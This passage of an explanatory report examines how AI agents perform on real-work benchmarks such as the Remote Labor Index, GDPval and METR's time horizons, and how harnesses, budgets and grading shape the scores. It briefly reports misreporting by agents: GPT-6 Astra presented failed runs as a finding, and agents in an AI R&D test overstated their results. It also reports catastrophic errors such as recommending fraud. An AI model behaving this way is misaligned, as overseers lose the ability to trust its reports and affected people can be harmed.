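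An automation rate also doesn't distinguish an agent that almost finishes a project from one that delivers an empty file. To measure smaller improvements, judges compared pairs of agents on the same project, and the researchers converted the results into Elo scores, the rating system used in chess. A 400-point lead means the odds are ten to one that judges will prefer the higher-rated agent. With the freelancers' work fixed at 1,000, Manus, a general-purpose agent, scored 509 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 411. That 98-point gap means judges would favour Manus about 64% of the time, even though both agents failed almost every project.

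### From 2.5% to 15.8%

Manus led the first results, published in October 2025, with six projects out of 240, or 2.5%. Those six were worth $1,720 of the set's $143,991, or 1.2%, so on average they were worth less than the other projects.

The table shows selected results from the ranking on Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* page. The project counts follow from the percentages.

| Agent | Automation rate (%) | Projects out of 240 |
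|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.83 | 2 |
| GPT-5 | 1.67 | 4 |
| GPT-5.2 | 2.50 | 6 |
| Manus, first version | 2.50 | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 3.75 | 9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.17 | 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25 | 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.33 | 20 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.80 | 38 |

The last three agents joined the ranking in mid-2026. Fable 5 leads Opus 4.8 by 18 projects, which is probably not due to chance. The five-project gap between Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 could easily be.

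Early reports gave Fable 5 a slightly higher score, such as the 16.1% in Clark's *Import AI 464* (2026). *AI打工大排行* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, explains that US export controls had interrupted the tests, leaving results for only 218 of the 240 projects. That score works out to 35 successes. Even if Fable 5 had failed the other 22 projects, it would have scored 14.6%, still well ahead of the other models. The current figure of 15.8% matches 38 successes out of 240, so it probably covers the whole set, with three more successes among the last 22 projects.

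Better models account for only part of the rise from 2.5%. The first agents could spend up to $30 on each project. In 2026, the Center for AI Safety allowed $50 per project, and $150 for Fable 5. The newer agents also had stronger harnesses and a critic to review their work.

The July ranking predates GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, so current agents may well complete more of these projects.

### How the work falls short

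In 2025, many failures were obvious. Mazeika and colleagues grouped the judges' written reasons from about 400 evaluations by type of problem and counted how many pieces of work had each type. Some pieces had more than one.

| Problem | Share of the agents' work (%) |
|---|---|
| Poor quality | 45.6 |
| Incomplete | 35.7 |
| Corrupt, empty or unusable files | 17.6 |
| Files that didn't match each other | 14.8 |

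One agent delivered an eight-second video when the client had asked for eight minutes. Others made child-like drawings from simple shapes, or floor plans that didn't match the client's sketch. In one set of pictures, a house looked different from one view to the next. Inconsistencies like this were especially common when agents used AI image and video generators, probably because each picture comes from a separate request.

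The agents' few successes were in narrower jobs. They created sound effects for a retro video game, separated a singer's voice from the accompaniment, and merged a voice-over with intro and outro music. They also made some acceptable logos and advertisements, wrote reports, and programmed interactive charts. An agent can do most of these jobs by writing text or code, or by calling a specialised tool once.

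By mid-2026, some failures took a trained eye to notice. In one project, a client wants to see an engagement ring with a marquise-cut stone (a pointed oval) instead of its current emerald-cut stone (a rectangle). The agent receives a reference photo and a table of specifications, and must deliver a new 3D model and realistic pictures of the ring in rose gold and yellow gold.

Fable 5's ring looked much better than those of earlier models, but close up, the prongs that hold the stone were crudely rounded, and the Center called the design unprofessional. A customer might not notice the prongs in a small picture, but a jeweller working from the 3D model would have to redo them.

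The Center also shows a 60-second animated advertisement for a tree-care company. The only input file was a recording of the voice-over. The newer models' animation was smoother and better timed to the voice, but the Center says a client would not accept any of the three Fable 5 projects it shows.

### Does it pay to try an agent first?

An automation rate of 15.8% might still save money if a client could try an agent first and hire a freelancer only when the agent failed. Mazeika and colleagues measure potential savings with a statistic they call autoflation, the fall in the cost of the whole set of projects when the cheapest successful method does each one:

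autoflation = 1 − Σ min(human cost, agent cost) / Σ human cost.

If several agents succeed at a project, the formula uses the cost of the cheapest one. If none succeeds, it sets the agent cost to infinity and therefore uses the human cost.

Suppose three projects cost $100, $200 and $700, and an agent completes only the second, for $50. The set now costs $850 instead of $1,000, so autoflation is 15%. But this leaves out the cost of the agent's failed attempts at the other two projects. If each of those also cost $50, the client would pay $950 in total and save only 5%.

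A client who doesn't know in advance which projects an agent will complete has to pay for the failures as well. If an attempt costs *c* and succeeds with probability *p*, trying it first on a job with human price *P* saves money on average only if

*pP* > *c*.

Fable 5 has a success rate of 15.8%, so if it used its full budget of $150, trying it first would save money on average only for jobs that cost more than $150 / 0.158, or about $950. For Opus 4.8, which had a budget of $50 and a success rate of 8.33%, the threshold would be $600. The median project costs $200, so at these budgets, trying either agent first would lose money on a typical project, even before counting the time the client spends checking the work.

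These figures are rough. The budgets were upper limits, and most projects cost less. If an attempt with Fable 5 cost $30, the job would have to cost only about $190. The calculation also assumes that an agent is equally likely to succeed at cheap and expensive jobs, which was not true of Manus in 2025. A client who can predict which jobs agents do well, such as simple audio jobs, could get much better results than average.

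### Office documents

Agents do far better on GDPval, although it also compares their work with a professional's. Professionals in 44 occupations, such as lawyers, nurses and accountants, wrote its tasks. Most tasks require a document, spreadsheet or slides, and come with the files needed. Other experts from the same occupation compare the agent's work with a professional's without knowing which is which.

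OpenAI published the first results in September 2025, from 220 of the 1,320 tasks. Claude Opus 4.1 had the highest win-or-tie rate, at 47.6%, and GPT-5 scored 38.8%. By December 2025, OpenAI was reporting 70.9% for GPT-5.2. That model is now about a year old, so its score doesn't show the limit of current agents.

In GDPval, the agent gets a clear request and the right files. In an actual job, somebody has to notice that the work needs doing, find the files and ask what the client wants. A win-or-tie rate of 70.9% therefore does not mean that a firm could hand over 70.9% of its work. Mazeika and colleagues argue that GDPval shows how much models could help professionals, but can't measure whether they could complete whole projects alone.

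Experts also disagree about which work is better. Human graders agreed with one another only about 70% of the time, according to the economics podcast Justified Posteriors. Many of the wins and losses must therefore depend on taste, and a difference of a few points between models may not matter to a customer.

Some losses are much more serious than others. According to the podcast, 2.7% of the agents' losses involved a catastrophic error, such as insulting a customer, recommending fraud or suggesting something that could physically hurt someone. At that rate, an agent that loses six comparisons in ten would make about 16 such errors in every 1,000 tasks. These errors count the same in the win-or-tie rate as losses over slightly clumsy wording, although a single one might outweigh hundreds of good reports for an employer.

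APEX-Agents is closer to ordinary office work because the agent has to find the information it needs. Investment bankers, management consultants and corporate lawyers wrote the tasks, each set in a simulated workplace full of files. An agent might have to find the right version of a financial model, change an assumption and carry the result into another document. It fails the task if it misses a single criterion. When Mercor released the test in January 2026, the best agent, which used Gemini 3 Flash, completed 24.0% of the tasks on its first attempt, with GPT-5.2 just behind.

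### Grading real projects without human judges

Human judges are slow and expensive, and they disagree with one another. Agents' Last Exam avoids them by turning each expert's project into a task that can be graded objectively. Song says in the announcement quoted by *AI #172* that more than 300 experts from over 100 institutions helped build it, in fields including science, engineering, medicine, law and finance.

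This makes the test easy to repeat, so developers can run it on every new model. But while a program can check that a calculation is correct or that a drawing has the right dimensions, it would have trouble recognizing that the prongs on Fable 5's ring are crude. Agents' Last Exam is therefore better evidence of whether agents get the technical content of a job right than of whether a client would like the result.

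On Agents' Last Exam, some models cost far more than others that perform about as well. Song placed Fable 5, GPT-5.5 and Composer 2.5, a model from the coding company Cursor, in the same performance group. An average task cost about $15.70 with Fable 5, $3.80 with GPT-5.5 and $1.33 with Composer 2.5. Judging by this test alone, an employer would have had little reason to pay almost twelve times as much for Fable 5 as for Composer 2.5. But Fable 5 completed two and a half times as many projects as GPT-5.5 on the Remote Labor Index, so its extra ability may matter mainly for work that Agents' Last Exam doesn't grade.

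### Agents as new employees at Epoch AI

Epoch AI, the research group that found errors in OSWorld, has tested whether agents could do its own work. In an earlier test by one of its researchers, Anson Ho, the agents failed every task. Mantell and Stewart (2026) describe the larger test that the group then set up in *The Epoch Brief*. Six models each attempted 11 tasks once, without human help. The tasks covered graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres and research design.

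Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led in October 2026, each meeting an average of 65% of the items in a rubric that describes what Epoch expects of a human employee. By that standard, the work on every task still needed revision or would have been rejected.

One task was to run a pilot experiment on several language models. GPT-6 Astra gave those models too few tokens to finish their answers, so 22% of the runs returned nothing. It then reported the missing answers as an important finding about the models' abilities. Most of the experiment may have been sound, and a grader using a rubric would give credit for those parts. But the mistake was in the main conclusion, so anyone who trusted the report would have been misled about the models' abilities.

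The leading models generally did well on clearly defined work, such as programming and data analysis, and worse when they had to infer what was wanted from examples or interpret their own results. In a design task, for example, Fable 5.1 had plenty of examples of Epoch's style but still produced a chart with far too much information, while a human designer given the same task made a simple one. Models with openly available weights struggled even with the clearly defined tasks.

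The missing 35% is also likely to be the harder part of the work. Hong and colleagues point out that agents could suggest promising research directions but had trouble turning them into runnable experiments. If an agent meets 13 of the 20 items on a rubric and the other seven need an experienced researcher, the agent has saved much less than 65% of the time. The researcher also has to find out which seven are wrong.

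Epoch had already dropped one task, making basic charts, because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on its first try. Staff now partly automate that step in their daily work. If Epoch removes tasks once agents can do them, the remaining tasks will always be ones that agents fail, and the average score could stay at 65% while agents take over more of the work.

Epoch repeated the test in November with newer models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the top two on its general index of AI capabilities. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) reports that none of the six models met the employee standard. The result covers only a handful of tasks at one small research organisation with high standards, but it is some of the most recent evidence on whether the best models can do a skilled job without help.

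### Research without a set answer

Research is a hard case because nobody knows beforehand what a good result will look like. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, describe a test in which agents tried to invent a new way of training language models. Their target was to match the improvement from Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a method in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Human researchers had published the method too recently for the tested models to have seen it.

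The agents could use thousands of dollars' worth of computing time for experiments. GPT-5.6 Sol's best method achieved 15% of the human method's improvement, and Claude Fable 5's achieved 2%. In their written reports, the agents claimed more than their results supported. Two newer models did better but still did not match the human method, even though they already knew about it.

This comparison is demanding because the human method was chosen for the test after it had worked, and most human attempts to invent a training method don't produce anything as good. A fairer test of whether agents could replace researchers would give a group of researchers the same budget and deadline and count how many matched that method. The overstated reports are a problem however hard the target is, since a manager who relied on them would think the project had succeeded.

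### Why one model can score 2.5% and 70.9%

GPT-5.2 won or tied 70.9% of the time on GDPval, completed a little under 24% of the tasks on APEX-Agents, and automated 2.5% of the projects on the Remote Labor Index. The harnesses and settings differed, but not nearly enough to explain this range.

Part of the explanation is arithmetic, as the invented example below shows. An agent and a professional each do the same five jobs. Each job has ten requirements, and judges prefer whichever version meets more of them.

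| Job | Requirements the agent met | Requirements the professional met | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report | 10 | 9 | Agent wins |
| Spreadsheet | 9 | 9 | Tie |
| Slides | 8 | 8 | Tie |
| Chart | 7 | 9 | Agent loses |
| Video | 4 | 10 | Agent loses |

The agent met 38 of the 50 requirements, so it scores 76% if the test gives partial credit, as Epoch's does. Its win-or-tie rate against the professional, the measure GDPval uses, is 60%. If it has to meet every requirement in a task to get credit for it, as on APEX-Agents, it scores 20%. The win-or-tie rate is higher than 20% because the professional makes mistakes too.

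Raising the pass mark also lowers the success rate. Fortune (2026) reports on an MIT study that graded AI work from 1 to 9. A 7 meant the work was minimally sufficient, or usable without edits. Models from late 2025 reached that score on about 65% of tasks. The chance of getting a 9, for superior work, never exceeded 50%, however much time the model had. A company that needs an internal summary and one that sells reports to clients could therefore reach different conclusions from the same results.

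The type of work is probably the main reason for the gap between GDPval and the Remote Labor Index. An agent can produce most of what GDPval requires by writing text or code, and it can read the result back to check it. A Remote Labor Index project such as a ring or an animation has to look right, and the agent may need to work in professional design software to see what is wrong with it. The agents' early successes on the Remote Labor Index fit this explanation, because they included reports and charts much like the work in GDPval. Scoring can't explain the gap, because the standard in both is work at least as good as a professional's. Project length is also unlikely to explain it, because agents on the Remote Labor Index did no worse on projects that took people longer.

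APEX-Agents uses familiar office documents, but the agent has to find the relevant ones itself and then meet every criterion. Either requirement could lower scores, and the published results don't separate their effects. An employer could measure the effect of having to find the files by running one of its own tasks twice, once with the right files attached and once with access to the whole shared drive.

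## How long can agents work, and how reliably?

On software tasks, agents fail more often the longer the task would take a person. The research non-profit METR used this pattern to measure agents' ability in its paper *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the time horizon. An agent's time horizon is the time a skilled person would need for tasks that the agent completes with a given probability, usually 50%.

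A two-hour horizon means that the agent can manage tasks that are hard enough to take people about two hours. The agent usually finishes sooner. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

### How METR calculates a horizon

METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt each task as quickly as they can, usually with the same instructions and tools as the agent. The task's length is the geometric mean of the times taken in successful attempts. If one person takes an hour and another takes four, the length is two hours. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, count 228 tasks in the suite METR used until recently, typically with about four human attempts each. For 29% of the tasks, METR had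 no valid timings and used an expert's estimate instead.

An agent then attempts each task several times, and a program scores the results. METR fits a logistic curve to them. If *p* is the chance of success on a task that takes a person *t* minutes, the curve is

ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = α − β log₂ *t*.

Here α reflects the agent's ability, and β determines how much its odds of success fall each time the task doubles in length. At *p* = 0.5 the left side is zero, so the 50% horizon is 2^(α/β) minutes. At *p* = 0.8 the left side is ln 4, so the 80% horizon is 2^((α − ln 4)/β) minutes.

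A hypothetical agent with α = 4.83 and β = 0.7 has a 50% horizon of about 120 minutes. Its predicted chance of success is 67% on a one-hour task and 33% on a four-hour task. Its 80% horizon is only 30 minutes.

### From one hour to 27

In March 2025, the best model METR had tested was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes. Horizons at both reliability levels had been doubling about every seven months since 2019. A January update by METR (2026) added more tasks and lowered the estimated doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131.

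METR's November paper, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), reports that horizons now double about every 3.6 months and that public models reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. At that rate, horizons grow tenfold in a year, compared with a little over threefold at the older rate. If the 80% horizon is still four to six times shorter than the 50% one, as METR found in 2025, the 27-hour figure corresponds to 4.5 to 7 hours at 80% reliability.

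Capabilities "are getting harder to measure", in the words of the report's title. Estimating the task length at which a model succeeds half the time requires plenty of failures as well as successes, and the best models had stopped failing most of the old tasks. Only 31 of the 228 tasks took a person eight hours or more. Early in 2026, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours (Cotra, 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). METR warns on its page that measurements above 16 hours on that suite are unreliable, which is why the newer figure needed new tasks.

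The human completion times are another source of error. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran METR's analysis while allowing for uncertainty in these times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but the horizons were much less stable. A systematic error as large as the usual spread between people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 12-hour horizon could be anywhere from 5 to 28 hours. The direction of the error is also unclear. Counting failed human attempts would raise horizons by 28–47%, but METR thinks its human times are probably too long already, because the people it hires know less about each task than someone who does similar work every day.

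Equal steps on METR's chart may not be equal gains in ability, either. Nguyen and Fithian found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes are about equally hard for AI, so a jump in horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is much easier than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours. They see no reason to assume the relationship between task length and difficulty will stay regular for tasks longer than those in the old suite.

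Some work can't be scored by a program. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), summarising a report in MIT Technology Review, describes two tests of such work from the November study. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the evaluations useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

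In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) goes further and argues that real research work at AI companies is nothing like what the chart shows. By Naam's comparison, horizons at 80% success estimated from METR's data are 33 times those OpenAI reports for its internal work and 41 times Google's. The METR-based figures are extrapolated from a different index of AI capabilities, not measured by METR, which weakens the comparison. Naam's argument does fit METR's finding that agents do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judge the whole result instead of a program checking part of it.

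### How small errors add up

The calculation for the claims in a long report also applies to the steps of a long task. Suppose an agent gets each step right 99% of the time, errors are independent, and a single uncorrected error ruins the task. Its chance of completing a 100-step task is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. That chance rises to about 90% if the agent gets each step right 99.9% of the time, and falls to less than 1% if it gets each step right 95% of the time.

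Real agents do better than this. Claude Opus 4.7 averaged 318 steps a task on OSWorld 2.0, the test of long desktop jobs. With 99% reliability per step, it would have completed about 4% of the tasks, but it completed 18%. It may get more than 99% of its steps right, but many wrong steps, such as opening the wrong menu, are also harmless or reversible.

Agents can be much more reliable if they check their work. If an agent finds and repairs nine out of ten errors, a 1% error rate per step effectively becomes 0.1%, and the chance of completing 100 steps rises from 37% to 90%. When METR's researchers read transcripts for the 2025 paper, they noticed that newer models were much better at adapting to their mistakes than an older GPT-4 agent, which tended to repeat failed actions. Newer models still had trouble in settings without clear feedback, where errors are easy to miss.

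The assumption of independent errors can also be too optimistic. One misread instruction can spoil everything after it, and a step may be harder because it belongs to a longer task. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, tested whether longer tasks make each step harder, using chains of arithmetic in which each step multiplies the previous result by one listed number and adds another. An open model, Qwen3-8B, attempted 100 chains eight times each at two lengths, 24 and 48 steps. The 24-step version of each chain was the first half of the 48-step version.

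Qwen3-8B got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 attempts at the short version and 573 of 800 at the long one. A second model, gpt-oss-20b, showed a larger drop on chains of 48 and 96 steps. Much of the effect came from the longer lists of numbers in the prompt, although the longer prompt for Qwen3-8B had only 144 extra tokens. When Zhao gave Qwen3-8B the correct halfway value and asked for steps 25 to 48 as a new task, its error rate returned to about that of a short chain. These were small models doing sums without tools, so the size of the effect may not carry over to agents. But the finding suggests that splitting a long job where someone can verify the intermediate result may help more than the simple calculation implies.

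### Does an agent have a half-life?

The Oxford researcher Toby Ord proposed a very simple account of METR's data in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025). In this model, an agent has the same chance of failing during each minute of human time, however far it has got. Statisticians call this a constant hazard rate, and it also describes radioactive decay. The chance of completing a task of length *t* is

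*S*(*t*) = 2^(−*t* / *T*₅₀),

where *T*₅₀, the 50% horizon, is the agent's half-life. Doubling a task's length squares the chance of success. This answers a question Ord raises about horizons: why can't an agent that does a day's work just do it twice? If it has a 50% chance of getting through Monday's work, it has only a 25% chance of getting through Monday's and Tuesday's.

The table compares Ord's model with the METR-style curve from the earlier example. Both have a 50% horizon of two hours.

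| Human time | Logistic curve, β = 0.7 (%) | Constant hazard (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 89 | 92 |
| 30 minutes | 80 | 84 |
| 1 hour | 67 | 71 |
| 2 hours | 50 | 50 |
| 4 hours | 33 | 25 |
| 8 hours | 20 | 6 |

Ord judged, without a formal statistical comparison, that the constant-hazard curve fitted METR's data roughly as well as METR's own curve, although it has one adjustable number instead of two. The constant-hazard model also predicts the horizon for any other success rate *p*, which is *T*₅₀ × ln *p* / ln 0.5, where *T*₅₀ is the half-life. The 80% horizon is therefore 0.32 times the half-life. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet this gives 19 minutes, reasonably close to METR's estimate of 15.

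The prediction was less accurate for GPT-5. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) reports that GPT-5's 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes implies an 80% horizon of 44 minutes, but METR's figure was 25 minutes. METR's 50% horizons are usually four to six times as long as its 80% horizons, while Ord's model gives a factor of about three. Success therefore falls more gradually with task length than a constant hazard allows.

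Zhao describes later analyses that fitted a more flexible curve, in which the hazard rate can rise or fall during a task. In these analyses, the rate fell for leading models and fell more steeply for people. Ord changed his mind in 2026 and concluded that agents' hazard rates probably decline as a task goes on. An agent that got through the first hour without failing would then be less likely to fail in the second.

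That conclusion doesn't follow from the curve alone, because some tasks are harder per minute than others, as Ord noted in 2025. Suppose the hazard is constant within each task, but half the tasks at each length have a half-life of four hours and the other half have a half-life of 30 minutes. The agent would complete 55% of one-hour tasks, 38% of two-hour tasks and 25% of four-hour tasks. If every task had the same constant hazard, a 55% success rate at one hour would fall to 9% at four hours. The average falls more slowly in the mixed case because nearly all the successes on long tasks come from the easier kind. Zhao proves that a typical horizon curve is compatible with a hazard that falls, stays constant or rises within each task.

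Repeated attempts at the same task help separate these cases. Zhao used them to reanalyse METR's data and found no evidence of a falling hazard, and signs of a rising one for five leading models in the older dataset. However, this reading assumes that the first hour of a long task is as hard as a one-hour task, and the arithmetic experiment shows that the equivalent assumption can be wrong. Nobody yet knows whether agents become more or less likely to fail as they get further into a task.

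Ord's formula still gives a rough guide to how much shorter a task has to be when failure has serious consequences. It puts the 99% horizon at about a seventieth of the 50% horizon, or about 23 minutes for a model with a 50% horizon of 27 hours. The true figure could well be lower, because the formula overestimated GPT-5's 80% horizon. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons, because it would need many more very short tasks to measure them, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

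### Solving half the tasks, or every task half the time

An agent with a 50% success rate might always solve the same half of its tasks and never solve the rest, or it might solve any given task half the time. An average over single attempts doesn't distinguish between these cases.

tau-bench, a 2024 benchmark in which agents deal with simulated customers, popularised a measure that can. A shop that receives the same refund request from eight customers needs the agent to get it right all eight times. The probability of this is called pass^*k*, with *k* = 8. The older measure, pass@*k*, is the probability that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds. For a task on which each attempt independently succeeds with probability *p*,

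pass^*k* = *pᵏ* and pass@*k* = 1 − (1 − *p*)*ᵏ*.

A benchmark's score is the average over its tasks.

| Attempts (*k*) | Always solves half the tasks: pass^*k* (%) | Always solves half the tasks: pass@*k* (%) | Solves every task half the time: pass^*k* (%) | Solves every task half the time: pass@*k* (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 2 | 50 | 50 | 25 | 75 |
| 4 | 50 | 50 | 6 | 94 |
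| 8 | 50 | 50 | 0.4 | 99.6 |

The consistent agent is far better for customer service, because the shop can learn which requests it handles and send the others to staff. The inconsistent one is better for finding a mathematical proof that a computer can check, because someone can run it eight times and keep whichever attempt works. Without a reliable check, a high pass@*k* is of little use, because nobody knows which attempt to keep.

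Testers estimate pass^*k* from a fixed number of runs. If an agent succeeds *c* times in *n* attempts, the standard estimate is the share of all possible groups of *k* attempts that contain only successes. With six successes in eight attempts, 15 of the 28 possible pairs contain only successes, so the estimated pass^2 is 54%. Squaring the 75% success rate would give 56%, but that method slightly overestimates pass^2 on average.

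On METR's tasks, agents are closer to the consistent type. METR found that on tasks near GPT-5's horizon, which take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, the model always solved about a third, never solved another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If attempts at the mixed third succeed half the time, pass^8 is about 33% and pass@8 about 67%, so even eight attempts would leave a third of the tasks unsolved. Nguyen and Fithian found the same pattern across 26 models. In 83% of cases, a model's repeated attempts at a task either all succeeded or all failed, compared with about 60% if the chance of success depended only on the task's length.

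In a further analysis in 2026, Merlet Echavarría examined how long a task can be for an agent to have a 50% chance of succeeding on all of four attempts. Zhao reports that this horizon was on average 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter than the ordinary 50% horizon for a single attempt, so a two-hour horizon would shrink to about 50 minutes. If all tasks of the same length were equally hard, the reduction would be much greater, because the agent would need an 84% chance of success on each attempt, and even the 80% horizon is four to six times shorter than the 50% one. Much of an agent's apparent unreliability on these tasks therefore comes from particular tasks it can't do, rather than from chance failures on tasks it can do.

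### Work that doesn't get harder with length

On the Remote Labor Index, the test built from real freelance projects, agents' success rates were flat or rose slightly as projects got longer, measured by how long the freelancer had taken. The Center for AI Safety, which ran the analysis, decided against reporting time horizons because they only make sense if longer tasks are harder for agents. Models still can't do some jobs that are quick for a professional, such as transcribing music or playtesting a real-time game, but they can finish some digital art or programming in minutes that would take a person hours.

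Even the best agent failed most of the projects, so each group contains few successes, and a modest decline would be hard to detect.

The second study, *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026), is much larger. It reports preliminary results from the MIT project that grades AI work from 1 to 9. The researchers started from the US Department of Labor's catalogue of job tasks and used GPT-4 to keep those where a language model might cut the time needed by at least 10%. The results cover more than 3,000 tasks that involve text. More than 40 models wrote responses, and people with experience in the relevant job made over 17,000 evaluations. A response counted as a success if it scored at least 7, the minimally sufficient level.

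Success rates fell only slightly as tasks got longer. A tenfold increase in task length would lower a 60% success rate to about 52%. The gap between METR's 80% and 50% horizons implies a much steeper decline, from 60% to between 13% and 20% for the same increase in length.

The slope affects how workers would experience progress. Mertens and colleagues found a shallow curve, where better models succeed a little more often on tasks of every length, like a rising tide. On tasks that take people three to four hours, success rose from about 50% in the second quarter of 2024 to about 65% in the third quarter of 2025. With a steep curve, a better model would go from failing nearly all tasks of a certain length to completing nearly all of them, which they call a crashing wave.

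Mertens and colleagues estimate that the length of task models complete at a given success rate doubles every 3.8 months, surprisingly close to METR's estimate of 3.6. When success rates fall only slowly as tasks get longer, a small rise in those rates greatly increases the length of task that models complete half the time. In Mertens and colleagues' data, that length rose from three or four hours to a week in the same 15 months. This would look dramatic on a chart of horizons, but the success rate on half-day tasks rose by only 15 percentage points.

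The choice of tasks probably explains much of the difference in slope. METR deliberately uses tasks that don't split into independent pieces. It would count a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. Its typical long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals another problem. A long report, by contrast, can take a person all day because there is a lot to write. Mertens and colleagues suggest that the slope may reflect how many steps depend on earlier ones, which would make METR's curve steep and theirs shallow.

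Mixing different occupations doesn't seem to explain this. The slope hardly changed when Mertens and colleagues controlled for occupation and model. When they analyzed groups of occupations separately, they found that success clearly declined with task length in only about a quarter of the groups. METR has had the same problem outside software. Nguyen and Fithian note that human time poorly predicted AI success on video-understanding tasks.

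But the studies also differ in their methods. An agent can fail METR's automated scoring because of one hidden bug, while a person grading a long document may miss an error in the middle. Such missed errors would make long work look more successful than it is. METR also timed people on most of its tasks, whereas the MIT evaluators estimated how long the work takes, and random errors in those estimates would flatten the curve. To separate these explanations, researchers would need to time and grade both sets of tasks in the same way.

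For now, METR's 27-hour figure is best applied to work like METR's own tasks, which have linked steps and a clear test of success. Tracing a fault through a large program for three days fits that description, but spending three days on 60 product descriptions doesn't, because each one is a separate task. An agent that can write one of them well can probably write them all.

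## How far can agent benchmark scores be trusted?

A benchmark score depends on the model, but also on the harness, the budget, the grader and the choice of tasks. A flaw in any of these four can make agents look better or worse than they are. In several cases, evaluators have changed one of them and retested the same model, which shows roughly how large the effect can be.

### One model, two harnesses

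ARC-AGI-3, from the organisation ARC Prize, is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions. An agent has to work out the rules and the goal by making moves, and it scores well if it needs few moves compared with people. OpenAI reported a score of 99.9% when it announced GPT-6 Astra. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize reports both that score and a score of 62.7% for the same model on the same games.

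The two harnesses differ in what they carry forward. The standard harness keeps only the notes the model writes. The provider adapter preserves the model's private reasoning from one request to the next and compacts the record when it gets long.

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains why the harness affects scores so much. The official harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time from a list of past moves and some brief notes. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest messages. Keeping the reasoning and turning on compaction raised the score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%, while the model produced a sixth as much output. OpenAI has an interest in this conclusion, but the effect was even larger in ARC Prize's own runs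 of GPT-6 Astra.

| Reasoning effort | Score, standard harness (%) | Score, provider adapter (%) | Cost, standard harness | Cost, provider adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7 | 98.6 | $26,100 | $17,300 |
| High | 54.8 | 99.9 | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Medium | 38.6 | 98.4 | $48,100 | $19,300 |
| Low | 17.5 | 98.0 | $38,200 | $21,300 |

The two published scores come from different effort settings. At the "high" setting, the gap is 45 points.

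Both numbers are correct, but the higher one better reflects what a customer would get, since OpenAI's own products also keep the reasoning. ARC Prize still uses the standard harness because the harness gives every company's model the same interface, and because ARC Prize thinks a truly general system should be able to work with that interface. It now publishes both results, which means paying for two sets of runs. The two best runs of GPT-6 Astra cost about $45,000 in total.

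A team led by Princeton researchers built the *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, which appeared at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, to make comparisons like this routine. They chose nine models and nine benchmarks, and found that four or more of the models had been tested with the same harness on only two of the benchmarks. They then ran 21,730 attempts with shared harnesses, for about $40,000, and recorded the cost of each. On Online Mind2Web, a test of using real websites, one combination of model and harness cost $171 and another $1,577, but their accuracy differed by only two points. The most expensive model was among the best choices for its price on just one of the nine benchmarks.

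Testing every model with the same harness can still favor some models over others. CORE-Bench tests whether agents can reproduce a scientific paper's results from its code and data. *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*, a post by the leaderboard's team, reports that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 42% with the standard harness and 78% with Claude Code. The older Opus 4.1 scored 51% with the standard harness and almost 10 points less with Claude Code, so the choice of harness determined which model scored higher. The team suspects that Anthropic trains its newer models to work well with Claude Code, and is considering matching harnesses to models.

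The choice of harness doesn't always have a large effect. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) found that neither product gave Opus 4.5 or GPT-5 a longer time horizon than METR's own default harnesses, one of which is a very simple ReAct loop.

A poor harness usually lowers a score, but it can also raise one. The Princeton team had to discard its results from one harness for tau-bench, the customer service test, because the examples in the harness's prompt included test questions. The team noticed this only after paying for the runs, when it used a language model to search the logs.

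### Enough time, money and software

Elicitation is evaluators' effort to get a model's best performance through their choice of harness, budget and settings. The first Remote Labor Index runs did too little of this. In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, a review for Epoch AI, Brand and Burnham (2026) report that agents worked on computers with little of the relevant software and had one hour in total for projects that had taken freelancers an average of 29 hours. In the 2026 runs, the Center for AI Safety gave agents 24 hours, much more software, and a powerful graphics chip for projects that needed one.

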